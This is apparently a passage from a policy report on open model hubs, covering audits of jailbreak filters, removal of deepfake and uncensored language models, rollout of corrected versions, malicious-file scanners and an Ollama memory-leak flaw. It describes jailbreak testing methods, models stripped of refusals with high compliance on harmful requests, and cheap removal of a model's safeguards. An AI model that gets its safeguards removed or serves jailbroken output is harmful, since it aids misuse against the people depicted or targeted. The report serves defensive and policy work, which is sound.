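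An audit is most useful when the auditor goes back to see what changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* describes an example. On 16 October 2026, the company Aikido Security found 42 Spaces that imitated well-known brands' websites to steal passwords and other personal details, and it told Hugging Face the same day. By 29 October, all 42 had been paused or were no longer public. Aikido could establish this because it had a list of pages to check again.

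Aikido had an easier task because a fake Microsoft login page, unlike an image editor, has no legitimate use. AI Forensics also checked again in August and found Spaces that could still undress people in images. But it didn't say whether these were the same Spaces it had found in June, so the second check can't show how Hugging Face responded to the first.

The following procedure combines the strengths of both audits and would work for most attacks on prompts, including jailbreaks of language models:

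1. Write down which attack and which hosts the audit covers, and what counts as a success, before sending anything.
2. Choose the most-used services and a random sample of the others. Record the date and, where the host reveals it, the exact version of the model.
3. Send the published attack through the public service from an ordinary account, along with reworded versions and harmless requests that resemble it. Repeat each one several times. Never use a request that would produce illegal material if it succeeded.
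4. Run the same model without a filter on a separate machine and send it the same requests. If the unfiltered model refuses 80 out of 100 and the hosted one stops 85, the host's filter has added very little.
5. Have people check a random sample of the results, and publish the error rate of any AI model that sorted the rest.
6. Give the host the full list of failures and the date of the retest. Two weeks is reasonable for a filter, given that Hugging Face dealt with Aikido's 42 pages in 13 days.
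7. On that date, repeat the test on the same services and on some new ones. Include wordings that the host has never seen, in case it has blocked only the ones in the report.

The dummy Spaces aren't on this list. They measured demand, which an auditor doesn't need to know to test a filter, and they required logging strangers' requests.

A good result is stronger evidence when the test includes more requests. If a filter stops all of n independent test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A filter that stops all 30 requests in a test could therefore still miss one attack in ten. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 requests, all of them stopped, and the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Hosts also change their models and filters without notice, so testers should repeat the test a few months after a service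 passes.

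## Removing models from a hub

When Hugging Face pauses a Space, visitors can no longer use it. Blocking a downloadable model leaves existing copies untouched but stops new downloads from that page, so people who want the model have to find it somewhere else.

### From a report to a decision

A removal can begin with a complaint or with the hub's own checks. Hugging Face seems to depend heavily on complaints. In July 2025 the AI news site Transformer asked the company about models for making sexual deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos of real people). A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and she invited people to report examples. She did not answer when asked whether the company searched for such models itself (Transformer, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

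Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, automated part of its moderation. According to Gorwa and Veale, by late 2023 it was running every uploaded image through an Amazon service that flags mature content. A human reviewer also had to approve new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a minor. But this check relied on uploaders to mark their own models, which anyone making child abuse material is unlikely to do.

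A moderator then has to decide whether the model breaks the rules. This is harder than judging most pictures, because a model's file doesn't show what it will produce. Someone has to run it, and the output depends on the prompt and on any other models the user combines it with. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a moderator could consider what the uploader intended, what people have actually done with the model, or what they could do with it. Intentions are the easiest to check, from the name and description, but also the easiest to hide. Evidence of actual misuse is mostly found outside the hub. A rule against possible misuse, applied strictly, would ban nearly every general-purpose image generator.

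Many deepfake models are LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that adjust a larger model. A LoRA can teach an image generator one actress's face without containing anything sexual, and the user then combines it with a generator built for pornography. The LoRAs Transformer found were easy to judge because most had file names or descriptions linking them to BigLust, a pornographic image generator. If the uploaders had used neutral names and descriptions, a moderator might have had to generate pictures to judge them, which could be illegal if the person depicted is a child.

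Language models raise the same difficulty. Yannic Kilcher let GPT-4chan post more than 30,000 times on 4chan, the message board whose posts it was trained on. One researcher entered harmless tweets into the browser demo and got a racial slur in one reply and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in another. But a user who objected to the model's removal argued that "a model is a tool", and GPT-4chan did have a legitimate use in research on detecting hateful text.

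Hugging Face had no rules for such a case in 2022. Its terms of service only allowed it to remove any content it had concerns about. That August, two months after the dispute, it published a policy that set standards for comments but left models and datasets to public discussion. In June 2023 it replaced this policy with one list of restrictions for all content. The list covers non-consensual sexual content, malicious code, and content that promotes weapons development or self-harm, among many other things. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers had handled it and how people had used it.

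The rules also let Hugging Face remove a model that breaches its licence. In August 2023 it used them to remove a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. The licence of the underlying software prohibited political and religious activities. Hugging Face at first redacted the removal request. After journalists covered the case, it released more of the text and said the rightsholder had made the request. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, had received similar requests from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide. Broad rules help a hub act quickly against a dangerous model, but they also make it easier to get satire removed.

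### Measures short of a block

Hubs generally prefer milder measures when a model has any legitimate use.

| Measure | What it changes | Who can still get the model |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Visitors learn about the risk | Everyone |
| Hiding it from search and front pages | Fewer people come across it | Anyone with the link |
| Switching off the demo and one-click deployment | Visitors must set the model up themselves | Anyone who knows how |
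| Requiring a login or acceptance of a licence | Downloaders leave contact details | Anyone with an account, even under a false name |
| List of approved users | Someone decides who may download | Approved users, and anyone they pass it to |
| Blocking the repository | Downloads from that page stop | Anyone with a copy or another source |

A warning is often enough to protect users from an attack, but it does little to stop people who intend to misuse a model. Hugging Face can require people to accept a licence and share their contact details before downloading a model, but Gorwa and Veale say this may be "friction theatre" because hubs don't verify those details.

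A list of approved users is stricter, and Meta used one when it released Llama 2 on Hugging Face. But someone has to manage the list, and the maker of an uncensored model has little reason to turn people away. This also helps explain why Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan after the company's chief executive had offered to leave it up with restrictions. Staff said they could not find a licence or access control that would ensure people used the model only for research.

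### Appeals and copies

Uploaders need a way to challenge a removal, because hubs make mistakes. In October 2020 the US recording industry's trade association asked GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, on the grounds that it bypassed copyright protection. GitHub complied, then restored the program after receiving legal advice that it did not bypass the protection. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers in similar disputes. A small hub may be unable to afford that kind of legal expertise. Civitai, for example, reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023.

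If the removal stands, the hub should look for copies. It can find exact copies, even renamed ones, by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing the file, for example by quantising it, changes the hash, so to find altered copies the hub would have to compare the weights themselves, as described earlier.

Removing a model once can leave many copies online. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, an app that generated fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people reconstructed the model and put it on GitHub, which soon removed those versions. Gorwa and Veale still found several copycats there in autumn 2023.

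The hub should also check what else the uploader has posted. When Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the deepfake models it had found, the company removed some of them. It left up a video model of an actress, even though the model's description referred to a film released when she was 15. The uploaders kept their accounts, and a brief search found many more sexual deepfake models under the same names.

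### How many deepfake models there are

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best count of downloadable models for depicting identifiable people. It identified almost 35,000, mostly on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Of 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

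To find deepfake models on Civitai, the researchers collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They searched the tags and descriptions for words such as "sexy" or "porn" to identify models made for sexual pictures. They also labelled by hand 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that were based on two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons.

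The total therefore includes models that people may have used only for harmless portraits or satire. It leaves out models without the tag and those that people share privately, and it doesn't measure how many pictures people made. The study is good evidence of how easily people could get these models, but much weaker evidence of how much abuse resulted.

Removing such a model doesn't stop a determined person from making another. Hawkins and colleagues report that a person can train a deepfake LoRA with as few as 20 pictures, in as little as 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. This costs little for a hobbyist who already has the card, but it is still much more work than downloading a finished file, especially for someone who has never trained a model.

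### Where Civitai's models went

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. Its earlier rules had allowed such models but prohibited sexual images of real people. Gorwa and Veale describe how hard those rules were to enforce, partly because people could combine a permitted model of a celebrity with a pornographic one. The ban offers a test of whether removing models from one hub merely moves them to another.

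Payment companies appear to have been decisive in the change. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai first made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it. The site still lost its card processor and planned to pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai then announced the full ban, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that it cited both payment processors and new laws in the US and Europe.

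If an unofficial copy of Civitai's notice, *Policy Update* (2025), is accurate, Civitai needed the ban to continue talks with specialist payment companies. The ban covered any depiction of a real person, even an innocent one, and uploaders kept access to their files for a short period before deletion. A payment company can thus force a hub to act within days, but it has no particular reason to spare satire or fan art.

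Many uploaders moved their models to Tensor.Art, another hub for image generation. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models too in July 2025, again under pressure from payment processors. Tensor.Art described the restriction as temporary.

Others moved their models to Hugging Face. That same month, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 models there that had previously been on Civitai. Many came from an effort to archive Civitai, and anyone could find them with a public search tool. A few accounts appeared to have uploaded a large part of the collection.

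If Civitai had roughly 35,000 such models before the ban, about one in seven had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. This estimate is rough because the two counts used different methods and Civitai's collection may have grown in the meantime. The models that moved could account for a much larger share of use, since people would have saved the most popular ones first. Still, the ban pushed many models to a hub whose rules already prohibited the sexual ones.

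Some of the sharing may have moved to places with no moderators. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from 4chan threads about making such images. Mentions of models, LoRAs and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, which the researchers suggest may reflect displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no earlier baseline for comparison. Posts mentioned file-sharing services more than twice as often as model hubs. Some long-standing members also moved to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, citing US law as a reason.

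The same threads suggest that losing an easy source hinders casual users. Of 17,702 requests for someone else to make a picture, only 62 got a reply with a picture or a resource for making one. The automatic classifier that identified the requests and replies made a fair number of mistakes, but the gap is very large. People who wanted pictures generally had to learn to make them, and some did. Of 71 named users who began posting pictures after taking part in other ways, 40 had previously interacted with members who taught these skills.

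Hugging Face had not solved the problem a year later. In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described more than a dozen tools from one user for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. Most of the accounts from the 2025 investigation still appeared to exist, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their models. It had also removed the model that made sexual pictures of a teenage-looking actress. That model had been online for almost five months when Transformer first reported it.

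Hugging Face could have found many of these models without waiting for journalists. The archive's search tool led directly to them, and the file names often indicated their purpose. Hubs could also share hashes of the models they remove. If Civitai had done this when it deleted its collection, Hugging Face could have checked new uploads against the list. Uploaders could evade this check by altering the files, but people trying to preserve an archive have a reason to leave them unchanged.

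A hub can also weaken its own removals. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user spent an hour downloading every celebrity model they had liked in case the models disappeared. In 2024 Civitai introduced Vault, private storage that it advertised as keeping users' favourite models available even after they were deleted from the site. A hub that wants a removal to work should disable downloads before announcing it, and should delete any copies in users' private storage on its servers.

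### Uncensored language models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) has the largest detailed count of uncensored language models. By 9 September 2025, it had identified 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, from 1,303 accounts. They had at least 43 million downloads in total, slightly more than the 38.4 million of one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face had over 2 million models at the time, so these repositories made up about 0.4%.

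Sokhansanj found the repositories by searching names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "jailbreak". The search terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", which could bring in models that still refuse harmful requests. The search would also miss uncensored models with innocuous names. Releases grew fastest in the second half of 2024 and then slowed. Sokhansanj links the slowdown to fewer notable new base models to modify.

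To check that the models were less restricted, Sokhansanj tested 20 of them and five unmodified ones on 50 requests. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Some of the requests were not dangerous but tested compliance with Chinese censorship rules, for example by asking for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The 20 models were mostly the largest recent ones from each family that could run locally, so the average may not hold for all 8,608.

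Most of these models suit home computers. The most common size is about 8 billion parameters, and more than half of the repositories contain GGUF files. Sokhansanj reports that people mostly downloaded versions at full or nearly full precision, and that quantised copies made up only 10.1% of downloads. That share is hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Sokhansanj attributes 2.76 million downloads to GGUF models but 9.2 million to a single account, mradermacher, and all seven of that account's models in the test were GGUF files. The count of repositories is probably more reliable than the breakdown of downloads by format.

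Inference providers can do little about uncensored models because hardly any providers offer them. Sokhansanj found just one among 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. Specialist sellers such as Abliteration.ai have since made some available, but most people who want an uncensored model still have to download one.

Hugging Face could affect most of those downloads by acting against a few accounts. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of them, and 20 accounts for 85.8%. But some of the leading accounts, including bartowski, mainly convert other people's models into convenient formats. Suspending them would also remove harmless models they have converted, which many people use. Blocking individual repositories would make more sense, although other accounts could upload the models again.

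It is less clear whether Hugging Face should block models that have had their refusals removed than whether it should block models that make sexual deepfakes. The restrictions it listed in August 2023 don't mention removing refusals. They do prohibit content that promotes high-risk activities, which might cover a model whose description advertises it for crime, but probably not one whose maker finds the original too cautious.

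### What removal gains and what it costs

Removing a model works best when the model is large and hard to recreate. The most common repository size in Sokhansanj's data is 15.8 GB, so serving 10,000 downloads means sending 158 terabytes. Hugging Face does this for free, and an uploader who loses that service must find another host or pay. LoRAs are much smaller, so people can easily share them on file-sharing sites. This makes deepfake LoRAs harder to suppress, even though the case for removing them is stronger.

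Recreating an uncensored model also takes some effort. Sokhansanj cites a team that in 2024 removed most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. That price would not deter an organised criminal group, but it might deter someone acting on impulse, who would also have to know how to do it.

A hub has to weigh these benefits against the harm to people who study or defend against misuse. In 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, which attackers were already using widely. Security researchers protested because publishing such code once a fix exists is normal practice and helps defenders test their systems. GitHub first proposed banning tools that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting users, it adopted a narrower rule aimed at attackers who used GitHub's own servers to deliver malicious software.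 Under this rule, it could restrict automated downloads while still letting people download the code manually.

A model hub could follow the same principle by cutting off automated access when an attack depends on it, but leaving the files available for study. This wouldn't help much with an uncensored model, because someone needs to download it only once. Researchers also need such models. Sokhansanj could not have tested the 20 uncensored models without downloading them, and a security team may need one to reproduce an attack.

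For a general-purpose uncensored model, hiding it from search and requiring a login is usually a better first step than blocking it. This makes the model harder to find casually but still lets researchers use it. Hubs should block a sexual LoRA of a named person who hasn't consented, remove the copies and suspend uploaders who keep posting more. Such a LoRA has almost no legitimate use that would justify public downloads, and researchers who need to examine it can ask the hub for access. Hubs should also quickly block malicious files and warn everyone who downloaded them.

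### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act makes a host responsible for illegal content if it knows about the content and doesn't remove it promptly. Gorwa and Veale explain that this knowledge must be specific. A complaint establishes it if it is precise enough for a diligent company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal investigation. The uploader can challenge the removal through a complaint of their own.

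This system works better for illegal pictures than for illegal models. A list of links like the one Transformer sent is certainly specific, but the host must also be able to see that a model is illegal, which may not be apparent if the model has a neutral name. The EU's new ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images may help, but it is unsettled whether the ban covers model files on a hub. The Digital Services Act also requires hosts to apply their own terms proportionately, which could matter to a company that prohibits certain models but leaves reported examples online.

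The Act's heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023. Hugging Face did not publish a figure, but Gorwa and Veale thought its user count was likely to be much smaller.

US law requires less of hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Act protects them from liability for most material that users upload, even after a complaint. The main exception is copyright, where a host must act on a valid notice to keep its protection. An uploader who wants to contest the removal has to give their identity, so an anonymous uploader might accept the removal instead.

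The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires public platforms to remove them. Medeiros and colleagues point out that US law covers only the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, not those who supply the models or teach others to use them. A victim could probably make a hub delete sexual preview pictures from a model's page, but not the model that produced them.

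British law goes further in some respects. It already treats data convertible into an indecent image of a child as illegal, and Gorwa and Veale think this would include some generative models. Parliament has also passed a law against distributing tools for sexual deepfakes, but it had not taken effect when Transformer reported on it in June 2026.

### What Nvidia's purchase may change

As Hugging Face's owner, Nvidia could pay for a much larger moderation team. Hugging Face's annualized revenue had only just reached $100 million in June 2026, so the extra money might noticeably speed up its review of reports. The sale alone would not bring the hub under the EU's strictest rules, because the threshold depends on the number of users.

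Nvidia has less reason to want strict rules, because it sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models. It would also be harder to influence through payment companies, which had power over Civitai because the site sold memberships and its own currency to individuals by card. Nvidia earns its money from selling hardware to businesses, so pressure on Hugging Face would have to come mainly from regulators, large customers and the press.

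The purchase also creates a conflict of interest. When GitHub removed the Exchange code in 2021, critics suspected that it was protecting Microsoft, which had bought GitHub three years earlier. Hugging Face could face the same suspicion if someone uploads a model or program that exploits a flaw in Nvidia's software. It already publishes at least some of the removal requests it receives from governments and companies, and had listed ten by November 2023. If it published every removal, with the rule it applied and how long the removal took, outsiders could check whether its decisions change under Nvidia. It would need to start before the sale closes, so that outsiders can compare decisions from before and after.

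## Supplying a corrected version

Removing a vulnerable model leaves its users to find another one. A corrected version lets them keep the model they have built on, which gives them more reason to cooperate. How far a correction spreads depends on which part of the model was at fault and who has to act for it to reach each copy.

### Weights, packaged files and serving software

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets several smaller files along with the weights. One is the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single piece of text that the model reads. It marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, and it lists any tools the model may use. Another file controls how the software splits that text into tokens. Serving software such as vLLM or Ollama loads these files and runs the model.

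A developer can correct the weights by training the model further or editing them directly, but everyone then has to download many gigabytes again. The template is usually a small text file, so it is much easier to fix and distribute. A correction to the serving software changes none of the model's files and protects every model the software runs.

Some corrections involve more than one of these parts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes with a Python program instead of the usual template. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that vLLM has its own implementation of this program. If Moonshot AI corrected a mistake in the original, vLLM's developers might have to make the same change, and users would then need a new version of vLLM as well.

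In March 2026 a new version of Ollama fixed a problem that made Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models repeat themselves. PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models, Fixes GPU/CPU Split & MLX Crashes* (2026) reports that users might also have to download the models again. Anyone who updated only Ollama could therefore still have had the problem.

### Two models that changed after release

Moonshot AI corrected an earlier model, Kimi K2, several times in the summer of 2025. The inference provider FriendliAI (2025) reproduces the developer's list of changes. On 15 July Moonshot AI fixed a mistake in the chat template that broke conversations with several turns of tool use. Three days later it changed the template again and updated the default system prompt, the instructions the model gets when nobody supplies others. It made further changes on 11 August.

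A contributor to Kimi K2's Hugging Face page wrote in *Update tokenizer_config.json* that the old template left out all of the model's previous tool calls, and that correcting it raised the model's score on a test of airline customer service from 14% to 50%. This is one person's measurement, but the explanation is believable, because an agent that can't see what it has already done will struggle to finish a job. A provider that copied Kimi K2 in its first days and never checked for changes could have gone on serving a much worse agent with the same weights.

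More recently, Google updated every size of Gemma 4 to improve its use of tools and stop it from cutting answers short, according to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*. Google kept the same name for the updated models, and users objected.

The people who make quantised copies then had to update the templates in them. A Hugging Face user, danielhanchen (2026), added Google's new template to a copy of the small E4B model on 17 July 2026, to a copy of the 31-billion-parameter model on 18 July, and to a copy of the 12-billion-parameter model only on 24 July. Although the same person maintained all three copies, users of the last one waited a week longer than users of the first. The software company Red Hat has its own quantised copy, and bdellabe added nine lines to its template by hand in *Update chat_template.jinja*.

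Some users may not get a new template even after the repackager adds it. *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* describes a mismatch involving bartowski's quantised copy of a Gemma 4 model. The copy's Hugging Face page showed a long, complex template, but people who fetched the same copy through Ollama received a much simpler one without tool support. Correcting the long template would not help them unless Hugging Face also changed what it sends to Ollama.

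A safety correction would spread in the same way as Moonshot AI's and Google's corrections, although neither company was responding to a published attack. Neither appears to have published how many users adopted the corrected files. Hugging Face could estimate this by counting the requests for each version in its logs.

### From the developer to the copy in use

An inference provider can load the corrected files on a few machines that handle a small part of its traffic, then move everyone over if nothing breaks. Customers keep using the same model name and don't have to do anything. The correction reaches them whether they want it or not, including those who were exploiting the flaw.

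But the provider has to notice the correction first. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud companies and other services may download a model once and then run their own stored copy. That copy doesn't change when the developer updates the repository.

A hub can offer the new version, but it can't install it. What happens next depends on the kind of copy:

| Copy in use | What has to happen before the correction arrives |
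|---|---|
| Provider's copy | The provider loads the new files |
| Software that checks the hub for the newest version | The software loads the model again |
| Pinned version | The user changes the version number in the software |
| Copy stored on the user's machine | The user downloads the model again |
| Quantised copy | Its maker repeats the conversion, and the user downloads the result |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Its maker rebuilds it, and the user downloads the result |

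A model name ending in "latest" can be misleading. On a provider's service it may point to a new version as soon as one exists, but on a home computer running Ollama it refers to the version that was latest when the user downloaded it.

Derivatives take longest to correct because many come from other derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of models on Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, 13 by quantisation and five by fine-tuning. Each of the other 128 came from another derivative, so it would normally have to wait until someone had corrected its parent.

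Repeating a quantisation is fairly easy. Correcting a fine-tuned model is harder, because its maker may no longer have the training data. If the correction changed only the weights, the maker can try adding the same change to the derivative:

new derivative = old derivative + (corrected original − old original)

Applying the correction to a derivative requires the derivative to have the same structure as the original. The correction may still fail if fine-tuning altered the same behaviour, so the maker has to test the result as if it were a new model.

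Pinning a model version also slows corrections, but software researchers recommend it. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that the weights, prompts and safety filters behind a general model name can change without notice, and advises programmers always to specify an exact version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) calls failing to do so a defect. Both also recommend updating the version through a controlled process. A team that follows all of this advice will adopt a correction after testing it, but one that pins a version and never updates it will keep the vulnerable model indefinitely.

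### The same name or a new one

Developers often change weights without saying so. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation. It counted 148 different naming practices. Even when developers distinguished major versions from minor ones, the kinds of changes did not differ significantly between them. These data are from 2024, but the complaints about Gemma 4 suggest that unclear naming is still a problem.

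Releasing a corrected model under the same name spreads the correction fastest, since anyone who loads the newest version gets it automatically. But the name then doesn't show which version a provider is running. Two providers might both list Gemma 4 31B while one runs the original files and the other runs the updated ones. If a router sends a customer's requests to both, the same task may succeed on one request and fail on another. After a safety correction, a jailbreak might work on only some requests, and a customer who tested it once could wrongly conclude that it no longer worked.

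A new name avoids this confusion, but customers have to choose to switch, and many keep calling older models long after newer ones come out. The best arrangement is probably a general name that always points to the newest corrected version, plus a numbered name for each version and a dated list of changes. Providers could also return the version number with every answer, so that customers could see when two providers serve different versions.

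The developer must also decide whether to delete the old version. Deletion breaks any software that is pinned to that version and needs to download it again. The failure alerts the software's owner but may interrupt their work, and copies that people have already stored keep working. Deletion is worth the disruption if the old files contain malicious code. For most other flaws, it is better to keep the old version available with a prominent warning, because researchers need it to check that the correction works.

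Publishing both versions lets attackers compare them and work out what the developer fixed. The main hosts should therefore get the correction shortly before everyone else. Moonshot AI already has a suitable channel. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that the company gives infrastructure providers early access to new models so that they can test their systems before users run into problems.

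### Testing the corrected version

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that the company set up that scheme because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and customers had no easy way to check. One test checks whether the model calls tools when it should and supplies the details in the right format. Another uses difficult mathematics problems with long answers, which reveal memory faults and damage from quantisation that shorter tests miss. A third checks how the provider handles images. The company plans to keep a public table of results.

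These tests measure whether a model works properly, not whether it is safe. To test a safety correction, a provider would also run the old and new versions, at the same settings, on the mix of attacks and harmless requests used to audit a filter. If the attacks fail on both versions, the provider hasn't reproduced the problem and can't conclude that the correction solved it.

Average scores can hide damage, so it helps to compare the two versions task by task. Suppose a provider tests both on 1,000 ordinary tasks, and the new version passes 10 that the old one failed but fails 30 that the old one passed. The net loss is 20 tasks, or 2 percentage points. The standard error is roughly the square root of the number of changed results, divided by the number of tasks. Here that is √40 / 1,000, or 0.6 points, so a 2-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer can examine the 30 new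 failures to look for the problem.

Each size and each quantised copy needs its own test. Google updated all the Gemma 4 models but published scores for the update on only two, the 31B and E4B. A template can also have more than one fault. In *fix*, a proposed change to the E4B template, a user reports that the model loses its earlier reasoning about a tool call as soon as the user sends another message.

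### Scanning the replacement for malicious code

People who hear that their model is vulnerable may hurry to replace it, so an attacker could upload a malicious file labelled as the fix. Hubs therefore need to scan corrected versions as carefully as any other upload.

The scanners are much better at finding familiar attacks than new ones. *ShadowPickle* (2026) tested them on malicious pickle files. For attacks based on an earlier collection, the detection rate was about 95%, but in one comparison using new attacks, the open-source scanner PickleScan caught none. PickleScan and another scanner, ModelScan, did poorly because of gaps in their lists of forbidden operations. A third scanner, Fickling, accepts only software components on an approved list, so it raises many false alarms. Some hubs have no scanner, and others have one that did not scan the test files.

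*ShadowPickle* recommends that hubs search for software components that attackers could exploit, and scan the lists of extra software that come with some models. Users can avoid much of the danger by choosing formats that store only data, such as safetensors or GGUF. Files in these formats can't carry their own programs, but a badly formed file can still exploit a bug in the software that reads it.

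### A flaw in Ollama

Ollama had such a mistake. MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10. An attacker could send an Ollama server a GGUF file labelled as containing more data than it did. Ollama would then read past the end of the file's data into other parts of memory, which might hold users' conversations or access keys for other services. The attacker could retrieve what it had read.

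To stop this, Ollama's maintainers had to change the program so that it checks the claimed size against the real one before reading. A hub's scanner would not have helped, because the attacker sends the file directly to the victim's server. Correcting a model would not have helped either.

The maintainers had a fix within a month, but users heard about the danger much later. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, says in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that it reported the problem on 2 February 2026 and that the maintainers shared their fix on 25 February. The next day, Cyera's researcher warned them that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless the maintainers said it fixed a security problem. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the maintainers did not say so in the release notes for the corrected version, 0.17.1.

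Cyera asked MITRE for a catalogue number on 2 March, got no decision, and obtained one from another organisation on 28 April. Mondoo's *Three Ollama CVEs* points out that security scanners that rely on the catalogue had nothing to alert on for about two months. Meanwhile, anyone could read the fix in Ollama's public code and work out what it was for, so the silent correction gave attentive attackers a head start over ordinary users.

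Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, and says that Ollama accepts outside connections by default. According to the catalogue entry, it doesn't. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. The ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the standard instructions for Ollama's Docker package, which many people use on servers, open Ollama to outside connections.

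Nobody appears to have published a count of how many servers installed version 0.17.1, but the response to earlier flaws suggests the number may be small. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet for open Ollama servers every day for a year, ending on 13 February 2026, shortly before the fix, and tracked the servers affected by five earlier flaws. By the end of the year, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the internet addresses with a vulnerable version had updated it, depending on the flaw, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared.

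The share of servers with a vulnerable version could still fall quickly. For one flaw, it dropped from 55.32% to 23.65% in seven months, mostly because old servers went offline and new ones started with newer software. A falling share therefore does not necessarily mean that owners are installing the fix.

These figures somewhat understate updating, because a server that changed both its address and its version would count as one server leaving and another arriving. The servers that disappeared also had no chance to update at the same address. But even if only 35% of the addresses remained, 2.90% of the original total would be just 8% of them. People who run Ollama on a laptop could well update more often, because owners who leave a server open to the internet may be less careful than most.

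Some old versions stay in use for years. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found that about 1,000 of 12,269 open servers were still vulnerable to a serious flaw from 2024. Ollama had reached version 0.40.17 by 21 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), so anyone who had installed a recent version for any reason also had the February fix. The servers still at risk are probably unmaintained.

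Cloud and hosting companies could reach many of these owners. Xu and colleagues found that ten such companies accounted for 46.69% of their observations of open servers. These companies could warn customers whose Ollama servers are open to the internet, and change their ready-made installations so that new servers are closed by default. Closing a server to outsiders protects it from remote attackers even if its owner never updates Ollama.

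### Who installs a correction

Very few owners of vulnerable Ollama servers updated them, even though they stood to lose their own data. Someone who wants harmful answers has even less reason to install a corrected model that refuses more requests, and the makers of uncensored models have no reason to rebuild them from a safer original.

The main obstacles for people who do want protection are that they may not hear about a correction and that installing it takes effort. Hubs can reduce both by notifying people who have downloaded the affected version, including the makers of its derivatives, and by asking developers of serving software to have it warn users when a corrected version exists.

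A corrected model helps against misuse mainly when a provider switches all its customers to it and stops serving the old version. Even then, customers who want the old behaviour can get it elsewhere.

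## Estimating what share of use escapes

How much use escapes hubs and hosts depends mainly on how many people run models themselves. Nobody can count them directly, so the best partial evidence comes from scanning the internet for servers that their owners have left open.

### Servers open to the internet

*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes the largest such scan. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps what is connected to the internet, found 175,108 servers running Ollama in 130 countries.

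Most of these servers appeared only briefly, and 36% were seen exactly once. The 13% seen more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. A group of about 5,000 servers had high capability and an average uptime of 87%.

A total collected over months is far larger than the number of servers open at any one time. Xu and colleagues scanned for open Ollama servers daily for a year and found 152,137 internet addresses in total, but an average of 13,254 per day. Some machines probably appear in the total several times, because home connections and rented servers often change address.

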